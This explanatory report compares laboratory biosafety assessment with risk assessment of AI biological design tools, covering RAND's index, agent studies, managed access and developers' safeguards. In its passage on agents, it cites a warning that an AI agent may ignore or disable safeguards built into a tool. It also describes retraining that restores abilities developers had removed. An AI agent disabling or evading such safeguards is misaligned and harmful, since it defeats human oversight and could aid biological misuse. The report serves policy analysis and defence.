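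Nobody yet knows how often a rating based on published evidence is wrong. Testing the red tools would help reveal false alarms. To find dangerous tools that the assessors missed, testers would also have to examine some of the green tools and some of the roughly 1,070 that never received a detailed assessment. Zakaria's recommendation covers only priority tools, so following it would leave these missed dangers, the more worrying kind of error, undetected.

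Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings either, because the index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, take this to be a deliberate precaution against drawing attention to dangerous tools, and they followed the same practice. They wanted to know which American and British rules apply to protein engineering, the category in which the index found the most tools needing immediate action. Without the names, they had to build a substitute list from a public database, which contained 361 protein engineering models. They traced 42 of these to American institutions and 11 to British ones. They acknowledge that the database left out some influential tools and filed others under a different heading, so their list may differ considerably from the index's.

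Their weekend hackathon project also suggests that a red rating has little legal force. They examined 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents, and found none that created an enforceable duty applying to an AI-generated protein design before someone turns it into physical material. They did not have an independent legal check of this reading.

### The Risk Index Observatory

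The index describes a quickly changing field as it stood in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many biological tools in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most of the 57 tools appeared within 18 months of the research. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* used the index's data to show this growth. Zakaria warns that fixed categories may miss risks that arise when developers combine different kinds of tool.

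RAND acknowledges that existing assessments are "mostly static and descriptive" and is building the Risk Index Observatory to keep the ratings up to date. Automated web searches would eventually look for new tools, and a specialised language model would do a first screening based on their technical descriptions, so that experts could concentrate on the tools that seem most important. The public would see summaries on a website, and trusted government users would get the detailed assessments. In late 2026 RAND's project page still described the observatory as under development.

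Faster searching would shorten the delay between a tool's release and its assessment, which could help governments respond before the tool spreads widely. But the screening would still depend on what developers choose to describe, and the language model could wrongly dismiss a tool that an expert would have flagged. RAND could measure how often this happens by having experts review a sample of the tools the model rejects. If only governments could see the detailed assessments, outside researchers would face much the same difficulty that Manlangit and colleagues did.

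The part of the project most relevant to the Johns Hopkins argument is a calculator for developers. A developer would enter a model's characteristics and release plans and receive an estimate of the model's risk, with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. Developers could use the calculator before publishing anything, while they can still restrict access or change the model. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate. The estimate's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the developer's answers, and a developer who has never tested for a dangerous ability may not know that the model has it.

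## Where the laboratory comparison holds and where it fails

The Global Risk Index scores only the tool itself. A laboratory assessor would also consider who is using it, for what work and in what surroundings, an approach called contextual risk assessment. De Haro, a biosafety professional in the safety office of the California Institute of Technology, has tried to design such an assessment for AI. *Biosecurity Risk Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Synthetic Biology* (De Haro, 2024) sets out a seven-step procedure for institutions whose scientists want to use AI to design or alter living things. The procedure closely resembles WHO's five steps, including the grid of likelihood and consequence.

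### Six parts of an assessment

The table matches each part of a laboratory assessment with its nearest equivalent for a biological tool. "Inference" marks a match that De Haro does not make but that follows from comparing the two kinds of work.

| Part | In a laboratory | For a biological tool | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The pathogen | Capabilities that could contribute to harm | De Haro |
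| Procedure | What staff do with the pathogen | The task someone uses the tool for | De Haro |
| People | Staff and their training | Users, their skills and intentions, and any AI agent working for them | De Haro on automation; otherwise inference |
| Facility | The building | The computer that runs the tool, and any laboratory that makes its designs | Inference |
| Controls | Cabinets, protective equipment, training | Built-in safeguards, limits on access, monitoring, screening of DNA orders | De Haro on built-in safeguards; otherwise inference |
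| Review | Yearly, or after an accident or a change in the work | Regularly, and after a change in the AI, the law or the evidence | De Haro |

The comparison works well for procedure. De Haro gives AI a different starting risk rating for each use: low for vaccine development, moderate for protein design and high for gene editing. WHO similarly rates testing a dead sample as lower risk than culturing a live one. But De Haro wrote for an assessor who can ask colleagues what they plan to do. Neither the developer of an open-weight tool nor a government assessing it can interview everyone who will download it.

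The laboratory hazard, a pathogen, is harder to match to anything in an AI tool. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the American research consortium EBRC, describes a workshop at which several protein designers argued that a tool's designs are not hazards in themselves, and that a hazard can arise only when someone turns a design into physical material. On that view, the tool is more like laboratory equipment, which can make harm more or less likely but cannot infect anyone. Rivera accepts that a design must become physical to do harm, but thinks it better to spot a threat at the design stage than to wait.

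The comparison holds only partly for training. WHO counts badly trained staff as a source of risk, so training them makes a laboratory safer. Training also makes an honest user of a biological tool less likely to misread its output, but it makes a malicious user more dangerous.

### From a design to physical harm

If a design does no harm until someone makes it, an assessor needs to know what else that person would require. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes this its main argument. It calls for researchers to study the whole chain from a harmful intention to the release of a physical agent, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratories, instead of concentrating on the knowledge and design abilities of AI models.

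The experiments Peppin and colleagues reviewed covered only the first steps toward an attack. In one, 45 people with varying expertise used the internet to plan a hypothetical attack, and some also had a chatbot. The chatbot groups' plans did not score significantly higher. A similar study by OpenAI with 100 participants also found no statistically significant benefit. Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out the physical work, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no research linking better information to success at later stages.

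Assessing the whole chain can raise or lower a tool's rating. A large improvement in design may matter little if the user cannot make or test the result, while a modest one may matter a great deal if it sharply reduces the number of designs that someone has to test. A score for capability alone would miss both effects. But whole-chain analysis requires knowledge about bottlenecks, which CLTR found lacking, and a government that waited for a complete account could act too late.

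Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk from chatbots or biological tools, and they knew of no case of anyone misusing a biological tool to cause real-world harm. They called for continual reassessment, and the evidence has since changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed to confirm this. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had blocked scientists who used them "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

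This newer evidence mostly concerns general-purpose AI, and the blocked accounts do not show that anyone made a weapon. Biological tools have improved too, and researchers have used them to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The 2024 conclusion is therefore no longer a reliable guide to present risk. The argument for studying the whole chain still holds, because someone must make a design in a laboratory before it can hurt anyone.

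### Accidents and deliberate misuse

WHO designed its method for people who want to avoid accidents. In *Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Himmel (2023) warns that assessments built into biosafety routines may not cover misuse. Assessments that cover it tend to concentrate on biological weapons development. Many scientists know biosafety from their training but are less familiar with biosecurity.

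An assessor can use past accidents to estimate the chance of another, at least where laboratories report them. That works less well for misuse, because people who intend harm can look for the least protected tool and change their plans when they learn of a safeguard.

Himmel's solution is to add a separate assessment of misuse. For each risky part of a project, the scientist would ask four questions:

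- How easily could someone with harmful intentions get hold of it?
- How easily could they use it?
- How much harm could it do?
- How likely is it that someone would choose it for that purpose?

The scientist would do this while planning the project, get comments from colleagues and security experts, and review the answers periodically. Himmel accepts that the last question is especially difficult because it depends on other people's motives. The record also needs protection, and Himmel advises against compiling "blueprints for misuse".

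The first three questions correspond fairly closely to the index's measures of availability, maturity and misuse-relevant capability. The index has no equivalent of the fourth, but the threat modelling Zakaria recommended would help to fill that gap.

Even when the two kinds of assessment both consider a tool's maturity, they can score it in opposite directions. De Haro treats a newly emerging AI system as high risk and an established one as low risk, because new systems are less predictable and have weaker safety measures. In the Global Risk Index, maturity raises a tool's risk score. Both approaches make sense, because an unreliable tool can mislead an honest scientist, while a reliable one is more useful to an attacker. But combining them in a single score could cancel out the two effects and hide both risks. Separate ratings for accidents and misuse would avoid this.

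### When an AI agent operates the tool

De Haro applied the procedure to ChatGPT 4.0 and rated its overall risk low, partly because the model could not operate biological design tools. AI agents can now do some of that work.

In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven leading language models. They first checked whether the agents could choose a suitable tool. They wrote 61 questions and asked each one twice, once with a list of 53 tools and once without. Thirty-two questions described only a function, such as predicting a protein's structure, and 29 described a biological design goal with some potential for harm.

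Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the simpler questions when they had the list. Many scores fell to between about 30% and 70% on the questions with a design goal. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the drop does not isolate the effect of adding context.

Lee and colleagues then gave the agents the software for two biological tools and asked them to attempt each version of some basic tasks ten times. Many agents succeeded often, though seldom every time. When agents failed, they had usually taken a sensible approach but made a specific mistake, such as mishandling a data file. The researchers thought a careful person working with the agent might catch many of these mistakes, even without knowing the tool beforehand. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably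 help. On most of the tasks involving viral proteins, two of the most advanced models either refused or were blocked by their developers' filters.

The study took place entirely on computers and did not examine whether the agents' designs would work. It therefore shows that agents can replace some of the computing skill a tool requires, but not that they can replace laboratory skill. The results may understate what agents can do for a user, because each agent received a single instruction and could not ask questions or take advice. Developers have released newer models since the tests.

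An AI agent belongs in the "people" part of a risk assessment, alongside the user. A biological tool can become riskier when a company releases a better agent, even if the tool hasn't changed. WHO expects a laboratory to review its assessment when staff or equipment change, and a more capable agent is in effect a change in both. A rating that covers only the tool could be out of date within months.

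The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief similarly recommends assessing agents and biological tools in combination. It says the combination could give novices access to existing capabilities and help experts develop more dangerous ones. It also warns that safeguards inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. For higher-risk work, it suggests extra authorisation, records of the agent's actions and human review.

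The companies behind the Forum are well placed to add such controls to the agents they host, but they have much less influence over an open-weight agent running on someone else's computer. In the RAND study, open-weight models did about as well as the others on a task with a harmless protein, although the task was too basic to reveal differences in more advanced ability.

### A tool with no address

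A laboratory has a known location and someone in charge whom a regulator can hold responsible. An open-weight tool can run on any number of computers, and its developer may not know where they are or who is using them.

Managed access restores some of the missing control. The developer keeps the tool on its own servers and decides who can use it and how. Users typically send requests and receive results without getting the trained parameters, so the developer can monitor requests and stop people from retraining the tool. Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, a biological tool, to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

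Rivera describes an existing scheme that is even closer to laboratory practice, although it protects data. The All of Us Research Program, run by the US National Institutes of Health, links people's genetic data with their medical histories. Before using its more sensitive data, researchers must complete training, pass an examination and agree to a code of conduct. Researchers must also describe each new project, and their institutions accept responsibility for them by contract. A biological tool with similar rules would have trained users, a responsible institution and a stated procedure, all of which a laboratory assessor would ask about.

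Managed access has drawbacks, however. Most academic groups cannot afford to host a tool and manage access to it, and they are poorly equipped to judge which applicants are trustworthy. Restrictions also stop scientists from adapting a tool to their own work. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, other researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been unable to examine the code. They also objected to a limit of ten submissions a day and warned that scientists would waste effort rebuilding the tool.

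Rivera concluded that managed access was not the most appropriate control for current biological design tools. The US government should first identify which capabilities are worrying, and also pay for public computing facilities where academics could host any high-risk tools that emerge. Identifying the capabilities first protects useful research from restrictions that may prove unnecessary. But developers could openly release a dangerous tool while officials are still defining what counts as dangerous.

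A first step would be to make developers assess a tool's risks before deciding how to release it. Chan and colleagues describe options ranging from fully open release, through access for vetted researchers, to keeping tools on the developer's servers, and observe that developers often choose openness by default, without deliberately assessing the risk. An assessment would cost far less than hosting every tool, and would identify the few for which hosting might be worth the money.

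### Changing the controls after release

Review is useful in a laboratory because staff can act on its findings. If an assessor finds a faulty cabinet, the laboratory can stop the work until someone repairs it.

A company that hosts its own model can do something similar. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85%. The safeguards had been stopping too many harmless requests, but Anthropic kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology. The company could change the safeguards after release because it still controlled access to the model.

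Control of a model does not guarantee that its safeguards are working. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month lapse in which Anthropic's filters for biological weapons content were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August report and downgraded its February verdict. The lapse is a good argument for regular review and for checking that a safeguard is switched on before an assessment counts it as reducing risk.

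The developer of an open-weight tool can publish a safer version but cannot make people delete the old one. Rivera sees no effective way to monitor or control a tool's use after open release. The assessment before release is therefore the most important one for these tools.

Some developers try to build lasting protection into a model, for instance by leaving certain data out of its training. Rivera reports that researchers retrained one genome model on the kind of data its developers had left out, shortly after its release. Chan and colleagues describe a newer technique that makes common forms of retraining less effective at restoring abilities a developer has restricted. That is a modest claim, so an assessor should not treat such protection as permanent.

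Reviews after a tool's release can still lead to changes elsewhere. Companies that make synthetic DNA can update their screening when assessors discover a new concern, even if everyone already has the tool. Rivera supports such screening but calls it one of the last checkpoints, so a failure there leaves little time to prevent harm.

### Two other ways to borrow from biosafety

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model that reached a specified capability, such as a certain ability to help with biological weapons, would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still used these levels to set out safety and security measures.

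Graded levels make it clear in advance what a company must do, but people can apply them without considering the context, as WHO found with its own biosafety levels. The policy avoided some of this problem by allowing safeguards to vary with the users and the setting.

Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, from February of that year, as a "comprehensive rewrite". It introduced public Risk Reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models, which is closer to the regular assessment laboratories carry out. Version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request an external review of these reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic, like a laboratory team, assesses work it wants to continue, so outside review matters for both. Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

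GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* applies biosafety to the physical laboratories where people do AI-aided work. Its argument is that AI will let more people attempt ambitious experiments, and so create more chances for accidents. GovAI is especially concerned about "grey zone" laboratories, such as hobbyists and poorly funded newcomers, which may handle dangerous material without adequate precautions and without meaning any harm. It proposes four priority measures:

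1. Require proof of biosafety standards before giving people managed access to high-risk AI models and other controlled tools.
2. Set up a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology, with a common way of classifying them.
3. Make insurers, research funders and investors take biosafety standards into account.
4. Set containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where automated systems run experiments, including conditions under which work must stop for review.

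Biosafety assessment applies to the laboratories directly rather than by analogy, because assessors already know how to examine their staff, buildings and pathogens. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, a 2026 paper on Africa, recommends adding AI-assisted design to countries' existing biosafety and biosecurity rules and training committee members to assess it. This would be cheaper than creating a separate system.

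The first measure would also help with managed access, since a developer could rely on a biosafety certificate instead of inspecting an applicant's laboratory. But a certificate shows that a laboratory works safely, not that its staff have good intentions, and the users Anthropic blocked in September were scientists. GovAI presents biosafety as a foundation for other defences, not a substitute for biosecurity. The measure would also miss grey-zone laboratories that use only open-weight tools, because they would never have to apply for access.
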